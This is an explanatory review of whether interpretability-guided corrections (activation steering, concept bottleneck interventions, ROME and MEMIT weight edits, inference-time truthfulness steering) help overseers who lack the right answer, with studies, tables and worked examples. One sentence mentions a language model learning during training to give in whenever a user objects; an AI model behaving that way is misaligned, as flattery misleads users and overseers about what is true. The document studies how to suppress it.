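# Do interpretability-guided corrections help when the overseer does not know the right answer?

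## What is an interpretability-guided correction, and what must the overseer know to make one?

An interpretability-guided correction is a change to an AI model's behaviour that someone chooses by examining the model's internals and usually makes by altering them. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. Much of the work now also involves changing models, though reviews of the field have mostly treated it as observational. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Hengyuan Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability methods into localizing (diagnosis) and steering (intervention).

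The overseer is the person, team or weaker AI system that judges a model and corrects it. An overseer who knows the right answer can often find some way to make the model produce it. It is much less clear how much examining the model's internals helps an overseer who doesn't know the answer, though that overseer needs the help more.

### Reading a network and writing to it

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that represents a chest X-ray as 768 activations. A person can rarely interpret a single activation, so researchers look for directions, which are weighted combinations of activations that track something recognisable. To find a direction for "chest drain" (a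 tube that lets trapped air out of the chest), Fel and colleagues took the average activations of X-rays with a drain and subtracted the average of those without one. An X-ray whose activations lie far along this direction probably shows a drain.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 probes to successive layers of a medical image model without changing the model. The last probe detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.839. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

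Unlike probes and averaged directions, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need labelled examples. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Fel and colleagues' SAE had 12,288 features and used 64 at a time. Somebody then has to work out what each feature means. For example, a language model described feature 216 as an oblique chest drain. Such labels can be wrong. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports a feature labelled "references to coffee" that sometimes stood for beans.

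Activation steering adds a direction v, multiplied by a chosen strength α, to the list of activations x while the model runs, so the model continues from x + αv instead of x. Bhalla and colleagues steered a small language model towards yoga while it completed a sentence about its favourite scientist, and the text changed topic to mention seven years of yoga practice. At a much higher strength, the model just repeated one word.

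Concept interventions need a model built for the purpose. A concept bottleneck model first estimates human-named concepts, then computes its answer from those estimates alone. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) uses gᵢ(x) for the probability that input x has concept i. For example, a fruit sorter might estimate "red" at 0.9 for a green tomato because the lamp gives warm-coloured light, and so classify the tomato as ripe. If a person sets "red" to 0, the model recomputes its answer and classifies the tomato as unripe.

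A model edit permanently changes the weights, which are the numbers set by training, or removes a component. Suppose the last step of a scan classifier computes a score w·z + b from activations z, and v is the drain direction, scaled to length one. An edit can replace w with w − (w·v)v. The dot product of the new weights with v is w·v − w·v = 0, so moving the activations along the drain direction no longer changes the score.

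A probe that detects a concept accurately may still give a poor direction for correcting the model. Every probe in Bhalla and colleagues' experiments classified its test sentences perfectly, yet steering along the probes' directions worked rather poorly. The researchers suspect that the probes had picked up accidental regularities in the training sentences. Fel and colleagues saw something similar with a bird classifier whose training photos always paired waterbirds with water and landbirds with land. They penalised the model's reliance on the background and measured its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. This worst-group accuracy was about 90% when the penalty used the difference of averages and about 80% when it used a probe's direction.

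### Oversight without the answer

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions of scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues (2016) define it as the problem of aligning a model with only a limited amount of human attention. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. An overseer who is only short of time can settle a case by spending another hour on it, but one whom the system outperforms can spend that hour and still not know the right answer. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, note that humans struggle by definition to evaluate tasks where the system outperforms them.

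This makes experiments awkward, because somebody has to know the ground truth (the right answer, established independently of the model) to score them. Bowman and colleagues address this with sandwiching, an approach proposed by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers pick a task on which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts grade the results at the end. In a simplified trial, people answered hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable assistant. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial was small, with 100 questions per task and data from four people for each result, and nobody looked inside the model. But the same design suits tests of corrections, because the scorer knows the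 ground truth and the overseer does not.

A blind intervention is a correction made without ground truth for the case being corrected. An oracle intervention is one whose content or target somebody chose using that ground truth. The same vector applied at the same layer can be either, depending on what the person who chose the vector knew.

### Four states of knowledge

An overseer who cannot answer a question may still know a lot about it. For example, a classifier meant to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays can learn to detect chest drains instead, because they are a common treatment and easy to see. Pedersen and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a model reached an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The lower performance on images without drains is serious because those patients may not have been treated yet.

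Suppose first that the overseer knows the answer to this case, say because a CT scan has confirmed the collapse. They can then use any tool, including overwriting a concept or steering until the output flips. But they could also just write down the answer, so a successful correction here is little evidence that corrections help overseers who don't know it. The result is interesting only if the fix carries over to scans that nobody has checked.

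The overseer may instead know the answers to other cases. Past scans with confirmed diagnoses are enough to train a probe, choose a steering strength or retrain the model, in the hope that what works on them will work on the new scan. Fel and colleagues showed how this can fail by building a training set of 1,152 X-rays, half showing both a collapsed lung and a drain and half showing neither. A classifier could therefore fit every label equally well by detecting the collapse or the drain. One trained on this set in the ordinary way got 33.3% on its worst group. Testing on another hospital's images may not expose such a fault, because the same misleading cues can appear in both the original and the outside data, according to *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*.

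The overseer may instead know which considerations are relevant. A clinician who cannot read a difficult scan still knows that a drain is a treatment and not a sign of disease. That is enough to look for a direction that represents drains and stop the classifier relying on it. When Fel and colleagues used X-rays with annotated drains to find this direction, the classifiers penalised for relying on it closed most of the gap to 56.0%, the score of the same classifier trained on balanced data. They then replaced the annotations with a language model, which scored the 120 SAE features that best separated sick from healthy patients for how spurious each seemed, meaning how far it marked something other than evidence of disease. Classifiers penalised using directions built from the highest-scoring features matched the balanced classifier, and in several cases beat it.

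That is probably the nearest thing in this example to correction by relevance alone, but it still relied on known answers for other cases. The 120 features were chosen using diagnosis labels, and the settings were tuned on 100 validation patients whose diagnosis and drain status were known. A worst-group accuracy of 56% is also too low to rely on. An overseer can know that a reason is bad without knowing whether dropping it would raise accuracy. In a hospital where most patients with drains do have a collapsed lung, removing the cue could lower average accuracy even while it helps untreated patients.

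Finally, the overseer may know none of these things. They can still delete a feature and change the diagnosis, but they have no grounds for preferring the new diagnosis to the old one, and deleting a random direction would be just as useful. The sensible options are to leave the model's answer alone or pass the case to someone who knows more. Handing the judgement to another AI system, as Fel and colleagues did with their language model, does not solve the problem, because the correction then depends on that system's knowledge of what is relevant, which may be wrong.

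### What a correction adds

Bhalla and colleagues argue that intervention is both a basic goal of interpretability and its proper test. If a feature means "references to Paris", increasing it should make the model mention Paris more. To compare methods on equal terms, they describe each one as translating the activations into readable features, editing a feature, and translating back. They tested the methods on four language models with 210 open-ended prompts and ten topics such as coffee, chess and snow, scoring whether the topic appeared and whether the text still made sense. Two "lens" methods, which read activations as if they were predictions of the next word, did best. They made the topic appear about 50 to 60% of the time without a marked loss of coherence. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of the methods.

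Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, take a broader view and judge interpretability by the decisions it enables. They call work actionable if its insights lead people to act differently than they otherwise would have, towards some goal outside interpretability. Such actions include corrections, but also a doctor's decision to distrust a prediction. One objection comes from the interpretability researcher David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven work on the grounds that nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues do not dispute this, and want usefulness to be tracked without being required of every paper.

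For an overseer without answers, both standards leave a gap. An experimenter who steers towards yoga knows what success looks like before starting. Orgad and colleagues' checklist asks for gains over standard methods, for results that generalise and for few side effects, and an oracle intervention could pass every item. So a measure of added value has to hold the overseer's knowledge fixed:

added value = accuracy of overseer plus tool − the highest of (overseer alone, model alone, same knowledge used without internals)

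The first two baselines come from research on human–AI teams. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23), so whether the combination helped depends on the baseline. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%, which is 14 points above people alone and 4 below the AI alone. Where the AI was better than people at the task, as it is in scalable oversight, the pair did even worse on average relative to the AI alone (g = −0.54).

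Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this picture is too gloomy, because few of those experiments told participants the correct response. In their reanalysis, AI explanations were associated with losses when participants got no such feedback (−0.31) and with gains when they did (0.3). The second figure is based on 24 results and its interval includes zero, and the comparison is correlational. Still, the reanalysis is not encouraging for an overseer who never learns the right answers, because their only feedback would come from whatever practice they can get on easier cases.

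The third rival is the easiest to leave out of published work. Orgad and colleagues call for it when they define actionability as the extra leverage a method gives over simpler ones such as prompting or fine-tuning (further training on examples). The comparison for the scan classifier follows.

| What the overseer knows | Correction through internals | Same knowledge without internals |
|---|---|---|
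| This lung has collapsed | Overwrite a concept, or steer until the output flips | Override the answer |
| Diagnoses of other scans | Train a probe and steer along its direction | Fine-tune on those scans |
| Drains are not evidence | Remove the drain direction | Mask the drain in the image, or prompt a model that takes instructions |
| None of these | Change an arbitrary feature | Keep the model's answer |

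Simpler methods such as prompting are often hard to beat. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested steering on three language models and found that prompting beat every steering method at following instructions and completing follow-up steps. On one model, a steering method did slightly better than prompting at deciding whether to use a software tool (42.0% against 40.5%) but much worse on the follow-up (16.25% against 24.5%). *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that steering can match or beat prompting when the target is coarse but falls behind as the target gets more specific. Sometimes the simpler methods do worse. Fel and colleagues wanted to stop a language model from learning, during training, to give in whenever a user objects. Filtering the training data and a prompting method did little more than slow down all learning, while a penalty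 on an internal direction limited the habit and kept the other gains.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how many errors a correction fixed and how many right answers it broke. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes good oversight as stepping in on wrong outputs while trusting sound ones, so a correction can be scored as errors fixed minus right answers broken. In an invented example, a classifier reads 1,000 scans and gets 800 right, while the overseer alone would get 700. An internal correction fixes 80 of the 200 errors and breaks 32 of the 800 right answers, which gives a score of +48 and raises accuracy to 84.8%. If fine-tuning the original classifier with the same knowledge fixes 60 errors and breaks 5 right answers, it scores +55 and reaches 85.5%. The internal correction improved the model, but its added value over fine-tuning is −0.7 percentage points.

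Testing the correction only on the 200 errors would have shown that it fixes 40% of them, but would have missed any harm to correct answers. On yes-or-no questions, a tool that reversed every answer would fix 100% of the errors, yet its tally would be −600. This is why studies need a random control, which applies the same intervention with a random direction to show how many errors disturbance alone would fix.

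Whether a correction helps also depends on how accurate the model already is. If the model's accuracy is p, and a correction fixes a share f of its errors and breaks a share k of its right answers, the net gain in accuracy is f(1 − p) − kp. This is positive only when f/k is larger than p/(1 − p). The invented correction has f = 0.40 and k = 0.04, a ratio of 10, so it helps any model that is less than about 91% accurate and harms any model above that. For a classifier that is right on 950 of 1,000 scans, it would fix 20 errors and break 38 right answers, and an overseer without ground truth could not tell the fixes from the new errors.

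## Which successful corrections were handed the right answer?

The best-known demonstrations of correcting a model through its internals date from 2020 to 2024. In nearly all of them, the experimenters knew the right answers and used them somewhere in the process. There are three kinds of demonstration: overwriting the concepts in a concept bottleneck model, rewriting a fact in a language model's weights, and steering a language model towards true statements. The three kinds differ in what the experimenters knew about the case they were correcting.

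| Demonstration | Ground truth used to build the tool | Ground truth used on the case being corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting concepts | Concepts and answers for the training cases | The true concepts |
| Rewriting a fact | A sample of known facts, used to choose a layer | The new answer itself |
| Steering towards truth | Answers to other questions, marked true or false | None |

These experiments showed that the parts they changed help to cause the model's answers. If overwriting the model's estimate of "bone spur" changes its grade for a knee X-ray, the model must be using that estimate, whereas a probe can read a property that the model never uses. To correct a model through its internals, an overseer needs to find parts that affect its answers. The overseer also needs to know what to change them to, and in these experiments the right values were already available.

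### Overwriting concepts with their true values

A concept bottleneck model computes y = f(g(x)), where g estimates the concepts from an input x and f predicts the answer y from those estimates. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained such models to read knee X-rays and to identify birds. The knee model estimated ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, then graded the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3. The bird model estimated 112 attributes, such as wing colour, then chose among 200 species.

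To simulate an expert correcting the model, the researchers replaced its concept estimates for test images with the true values, supplied by an oracle, and let f recompute the answer. Correcting two concepts per knee cut the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical mistake, from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. The bird models misidentified 20% to 24% of photos before any correction, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Corrections made them substantially more accurate, but only after several groups of attributes had been corrected. The researchers corrected the groups in random order, so many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in the photo.

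Koh and colleagues point out that a person can often identify a concept, such as the colour of a bird's wing, without being able to name the species. In both of their datasets, however, the answers had influenced the concept labels. The crowdworkers' original bird labels were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow counted as having black wings. The oracle therefore needed the bird's species to look up the "true" wing colour for a test photo. The researchers overwrote an attribute with its species' value only if it was visible in the photo, but they still describe the bird results as optimistic.

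The knee data have a milder version of this problem. Radiologists had scored eight of the ten concepts only for people whose arthritis had reached a certain grade in at least one knee at some visit. The dataset has zeros for everyone else, so a non-zero score for one of these concepts reveals that a radiologist had already found arthritis in that person.

Once the oracle has replaced all ten concepts, the prediction is f(c), where c is the true concept scores, so the X-ray and the image network no longer affect it. The result then measures how well the concepts determine the grade. They should determine it well, because radiologists use the same concepts to assign it. Correcting only two concepts is a more interesting test, because f has to combine them with eight that the model estimated from the X-ray.

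Giving a model the true concept values doesn't always help. Koh and colleagues trained one knee model with very little weight on getting the concepts right, and its error rose slightly when they gave it the true values. This control makes the other results more convincing because it shows that the gains depended on the model's concepts matching the human ones.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, argued that bottleneck models respond unreliably to corrections because their training never includes any. Their model, IntCEM, receives simulated corrections during training. It also learns which concept to ask an expert about next by imitating Skyline, an oracle policy that picks the concept whose true value would most increase the probability of the correct answer. Skyline needs the true concepts and the correct answer for every training case. The training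 also penalises wrong answers 1.1^T times as heavily after T corrections as before them, or about 1.8 times as heavily after six.

IntCEM outperformed earlier models when it received corrections at test time, though the method assumes those corrections are true. Once trained, it does not need the answer to a case to select which smaller questions the overseer should answer. That would be useful to an overseer who can answer those questions but not the main one.

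Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, extended concept interventions to ordinary networks, which have no layer of named concepts. They first train a probe q to read the concepts from the activations z at some layer. When a person supplies corrected concepts c′, an optimiser searches for new activations z′ that minimise

λ · L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

The first term measures how far the concepts the probe predicts from z′ are from the corrected concepts, the second measures how far z′ has moved from z, and λ balances the two. The network then continues from z′. The probe needs concept labels for only a small validation set. On synthetic data, corrections still had a clear effect when the researchers fine-tuned the network on 50 labelled examples.

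The same researchers defined intervenability, which is the average amount by which corrections reduce a model's loss (its penalty for wrong predictions):

intervenability = E[L(ŷ, y) − L(ŷ′, y)]

Here ŷ is the original prediction, ŷ′ is the prediction after the correction and y is the true answer. Since y appears in both terms, nobody can calculate intervenability without knowing the true answers. Fine-tuning a network to increase intervenability requires them too. But the definition allows the corrected concepts to be whatever a person believes, even if it is false, so intervenability is suitable for testing fallible overseers.

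A specialist could override the model's final prediction instead of correcting its concepts. Laguna and colleagues reply that a doctor may know the individual findings but not how they combine into a diagnosis. This is probably the best argument for concept interventions when the overseer doesn't know the answer, but their chest X-ray experiment is a poor test of it. The model had to predict whether a scan showed any finding at all, and the concepts were the other labels from the radiologist's report, so a radiologist who confirms one finding, such as fluid in the lungs, has already answered the question.

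More recent work has tested corrections that are sometimes wrong. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, generated pictures of cartoon robots and had models sort them into two invented types by their body parts. They then corrected the same bottleneck model using concept values from three sources: the true values, a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time, and a language model that was shown the picture.

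| Source of the corrections | No correction | At most one concept | All uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Simulated expert, 80% accurate | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.6% |

An ordinary network scored 88% on this task. The bottleneck model clearly beat that score when given the true concepts. With corrections from the simulated expert, it only matched the ordinary network, then fell behind again as the expert corrected more concepts. The language model was also right about roughly 80% of the concepts, yet its corrections lowered accuracy. Its errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept the bottleneck model most often needed help with. So an overseer's average accuracy matters less than their accuracy on the concepts the model gets wrong.

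Overseers also cannot correct a concept that is not on the list. Skirzyński and colleagues trained another model on a list of foot shapes that omitted some of those in the test set. Even with every listed concept set to its true value, the model correctly classified only 77% of the robots with unlisted feet, compared with 92% of the others. When an automated pipeline had labelled the concepts, setting them to their true values lowered accuracy, in one model from 71.9% to 53.6%. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount when the researchers only rounded the model's own concept estimates to yes or no. Changing a concept still changed the model's predictions, but the model had apparently been using the exact values to carry other information about the image, so the concept no longer meant what its name suggested.

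All of these overseers were simulated, and experiments with human users have to settle whether real people do better.

### Writing a supplied fact into the weights

With a weight edit, the experimenter usually supplies the right answer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a language model recalls a fact, using a method called causal tracing. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then reran it with noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that it lost the answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run, restoring the original activations at one location at a time to see which ones brought "Seattle" back. Across 1,000 facts, restoring activations in the middle layers at the last word of the subject had a strong effect.

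Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a weight matrix W in one of these layers as a memory that turns a key k, representing the subject, into a value v, representing what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It calculates the key k* by averaging the activations for "Space Needle" over a set of short texts that end with that name.
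2. It searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be.
3. It replaces W with W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*, so the subject now retrieves the new value. The matrix C summarises the keys in ordinary Wikipedia text and limits how much the change disturbs other memories.

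The supplied answer enters at the second step, and nothing in the method checks whether it is true. The main test set, CounterFact, consists of 21,919 false statements. Meng and colleagues chose falsehoods so that any success had to come from the edit and not from what the model had already learned. After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. It still gave the right answer the higher probability for 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before the edit. These results are good evidence that ROME can change stored facts precisely, but no evidence that it helps anyone find out which facts are wrong. The researchers presented it as a tool for studying how models store knowledge.

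ROME edits one fact at a time. A successor, MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), handles about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods, but the experimenter still has to provide every answer. MEMIT calculates a small change for each supplied fact and spreads the changes over several layers (*Representation Shattering in Transformers*, 2024).

Interpretability's contribution to these edits was the choice of where to make them. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing where a fact is stored helps with that choice. They took 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew, traced where each one seemed to be stored, and used ROME to overwrite it at various layers. Edits did not generally work better where the tracing effect was stronger. The correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13) at the layer ROME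 normally edits and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

That last comparison is a little unfair to tracing, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those experiments, layer choice explained much less of the variation (58.5% on average), yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at others. They also give tracing some credit for the general editing method, since it helped reveal the importance of the last word of the subject, where edits do work better on average. For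 a particular fact, though, success depended on having the answer to insert, and knowing where the model stored the old answer hardly helped.

The success rates reported in earlier studies, around 96%, were also too high. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and edited models on the questions those models got wrong, supplying the right answer each time. They then asked the same questions under normal conditions. For the model Llama-2-7b-chat, the success rate averaged 38.5% across six editing methods, with ROME at 58.5% and MEMIT at 55.2%.

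Much of the gap came from right answers leaking into the older tests. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The older tests used teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds in the correct earlier tokens regardless of what the model wrote. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with the wrong first name, the tester substitutes "Horacio", and the model may then get credit for "Coppola". The older tests also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, which hid cases where an edited model gave the answer and then repeated it endlessly or contradicted it.

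Yang and colleagues changed these conditions separately on 3,000 questions with the model Llama-3-8b. Their results for ROME form a sequence in which each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Test condition | ROME's success |
|---|---|
| As in earlier studies | 98.5% |
| Prompt includes task instructions | 93.0% |
| No correct tokens fed in | 85.1% |
| Another model judges the answer as a whole | 78.3% |
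| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% |

Feeding in correct tokens and cutting the output to the correct length both require knowing the right answer. In this sequence, removing those two forms of help accounts for about 31 of the 43 points lost. So these experiments used the right answer twice, as the content of the edit and as a hint during the test.

Repeated editing does further damage. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that successive edits with ROME and MEMIT increasingly affected other facts and erased earlier edits, although MEMIT erased only about a third as many earlier edits as ROME. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, ROME and MEMIT had success rates of 0.2% or less on all three models tested. A fine-tuning method given the same answers averaged 40.5%, but it also ruined most of the models' unrelated knowledge.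 These overseers knew every answer and still could not correct 1,000 errors reliably, so an overseer who had to guess some answers would be unlikely to do better with the same methods.

### Steering with answers to other questions

Truthfulness steering comes closer to blind intervention, because the experimenter does not supply an answer to the question being asked. The standard example is Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which Li, Patel and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of the same name. They had found that probes could tell true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more often than LLaMA-7B gave true answers. ITI finds the activations that distinguish true answers and pushes the model in that direction while it writes.

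They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to attract common misconceptions. Each question comes with several answers that people have marked as true or false, which makes 5,918 labelled pairs. The labels enter ITI at every stage of its construction:

1. The researchers run the model on question-and-answer pairs and record the activations of each attention head, a component that moves information between words. They train a separate probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones.
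2. They rank the heads by how accurate their probes are on labelled pairs held back from training, and keep the best 48. The most accurate probe scored 83.3%.
3. For each of these heads, they subtract the average activations for false answers from the average for true answers. This gives a direction θ.
4. They try various strengths α and numbers of heads on labelled questions and keep the combination that works best.

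When the model answers a new question, ITI adds ασθ to the output of each chosen head at every token, where σ is the standard deviation of activations along the direction θ. The researchers multiplied the share of answers that were true by the share that were informative, because a model scored on truth alone could get full marks by always replying "I have no comment". ITI raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

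Those scores come from questions that Li and colleagues had not used to find the directions. ITI therefore relied on right answers to other questions of the same kind, labelled by people who could check them, whereas ROME was handed the right answer itself. In a control on LLaMA-7B, steering along a random direction raised the score only from 30.5% to 31.2%, while steering along the difference of averages raised it to 42.3%. Disturbing the model's activations therefore doesn't explain the gain by itself.

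The effect carried over to other questions. LLaMA-7B improved from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which uses real Google searches, from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. These gains are modest, but the researchers did not adjust the directions or settings for the new questions. People know the answers to all of these questions, so the results don't show whether the directions also work on questions that nobody can check.

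ITI looks less useful when compared with simpler uses of the same labels. Li and colleagues gave several methods the same 5% of TruthfulQA questions and tested them on LLaMA-7B. Fine-tuning scored 36.1%, ITI scored 43.5%, and putting the questions and their true answers in the prompt scored 49.5%. Combining the prompt with ITI scored 51.4%. On the previous section's measure of added value, ITI alone scored −6.0 percentage points and ITI with the prompt scored +1.9. Prompting also mostly did better in Cai and colleagues' more recent comparison.

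## Can people correct a model's concepts when they do not know the label?

People can sometimes improve a model's concepts without knowing the label, but there is little evidence that this makes their final answers more accurate. Most tests of concept interventions, like those in the previous section, use true concept values and no human users. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) reports that corrections raised the AUROC for lung nodules by 0.139 in a test of this kind on cancer scans. The researchers acknowledge that the test assumes the wrong concepts are already known, and they call for trials with radiologists.

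There is still good reason to expect people to help because, as Koh and colleagues point out, the parts of a problem can be easier to judge than the whole. Suppose that five visible features each distinguish two species of sparrow perfectly, and that a person judges each feature correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. A model that follows the majority of these judgements will name the right species 94% of the time. If the person judges each feature correctly only 60% of the time, the model will be right 68% of the time. Someone who is right 73% of the time by looking at the whole bird would therefore do much better by reporting features in the first case, and slightly worse in the second.

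### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this in two studies with 705 people in total. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people judged whether photos showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person classified ten items without feedback. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of them.

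The model for each task used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "white throat" for birds. Participants worked with one of four levels of support:

- **None:** they saw only the email or photo.
- **Label only:** they also saw the model's answer.
- **Concepts shown:** they saw the answer and which of the six concepts the model had detected.
- **Concepts changeable:** they could also click on a concept to switch it on or off, and see whether the model's answer changed.

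Participants always made the final decision themselves. The table gives the share of their answers that were right.

| Support | Emails | Birds | Birds the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Concepts shown | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Concepts changeable | 83% | 83% | 89% |

With emails, all three kinds of support beat no support, and they did not differ significantly from one another. With birds, both kinds of concept support significantly beat no support, but the label alone did not. Neither kind of concept support significantly beat the label alone, however, so their lead of 3 or 4 points over it could be due to chance.

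On the emails the model got wrong, where an overseer is most useful, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. This difference was barely significant (p = 0.047, where the usual threshold is 0.05). People who could change the concepts had no significant advantage over the label-only group.

On the birds the model got wrong, people who could change concepts were right 60% of the time. Judging from the overall averages, people with no support were right roughly 70% of the time on these birds, and the other two groups 50% to 55%. None of these differences was significant, and the pool contained only four such photos. Still, the model's advice may have misled people about these birds more than the concepts helped them.

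Seeing wrong concepts can also make people doubt a right answer. In an exploratory analysis of birds the model had classified correctly, people who could only look at the concepts tended to reject the right answer more often when more of the concepts were wrong. People who could change the concepts showed no such tendency. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042), but neither group's trend was significant on its own.

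The comparison between concept support and label-only support also has a problem. The instructions for the two concept groups described all six features and listed which species each one indicated. The other groups saw three example photos of each species but no such list. These instructions might have raised the concept groups' accuracy even without the model's concept readings. A group given the same instructions and the model's label, but no concept readings, would have tested this.

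That missing group is the "same knowledge without internals" baseline in the measure of added value. Without it, the bird study can support an added value of at most 3 percentage points, because people who could change concepts scored 83% and the model alone scored 80%.

### The people who used the controls

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the bird study). When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, accuracy on birds rose from 83% to 86%, significantly better than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). The advantage over label-only support was not significant for birds before the exclusion, or for emails even after it.

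This exclusion makes the comparison less fair. People who chose to use the controls may have been more motivated or careful than those who didn't, while the label-only group still included its less careful members. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that self-selection explains the whole result, because the same exclusion did not improve the email results as much.

Their regression results weaken that argument. Before the exclusion, the odds of a right answer on birds were 1.98 times as high with changeable concepts as with no support, and afterwards they were 2.69 times as high. For emails, the ratio rose less, from 1.65 to 2.04. Motivation may also matter more for unfamiliar birds, where close attention to the photo is likely to help.

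In the bird study, participants were right 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% of the time when they changed none. This association remained among people who used the controls at least once, so differences between users and non-users cannot fully explain it. But people may have changed concepts mainly on birds they had already identified. The instructions asked them to correct the features even when they agreed with the model's answer, so a change does not show that the concepts influenced their decision.

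Bogani and colleagues attribute the rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% mainly to birds the model got wrong, on which accuracy rose from 60% to 65%. But those birds made up only a fifth of the items, so they contributed about 1 percentage point, while the other birds, on which accuracy rose from 89% to 91%, contributed about 1.6 points. The advantage over label-only support was also significant only on birds the model got right. Using the controls may have helped people accept right answers more than it helped them catch wrong ones.

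### How many concepts must be wrong?

People changed wrong concepts more often than right ones. In the bird study, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. In the email study, the figures were 22% and 9%.

The break-even rule from the first section applies to concepts as well as to answers. If people change a share a of the wrong concepts and a share b of the right ones, they reduce the number of errors only when w, the share of concepts that are wrong, satisfies

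w > b / (a + b)

For birds, this gives 0.05 / 0.38, or about 13%. For emails, it gives 0.09 / 0.31, or about 29%.

The models' test results imply that about 39% of the bird concepts and 10% of the email concepts were wrong. The table below applies those shares to 100 items of each kind, with six concepts per item.

| | Birds | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong at the start | 234 | 60 |
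| Wrong concepts fixed | 77 | 13 |
| Right concepts broken | 18 | 49 |
| Wrong at the end | 175 | 96 |

People's changes would therefore make the bird concepts more accurate and the email concepts less accurate. This fits the results for final answers, which were more accurate when people changed a concept in the bird task but not in the email task (82% with a change and 83% without).

The studies did not pick their items at random from the test data, so these shares may not hold exactly for those items. The number of changes people made provides a rough check. Email participants made 6.87 changes each across 60 concepts, which implies that about 19% of the concepts were wrong. That is higher than the test results suggest but still below 29%. The same calculation for birds again gives 39%.

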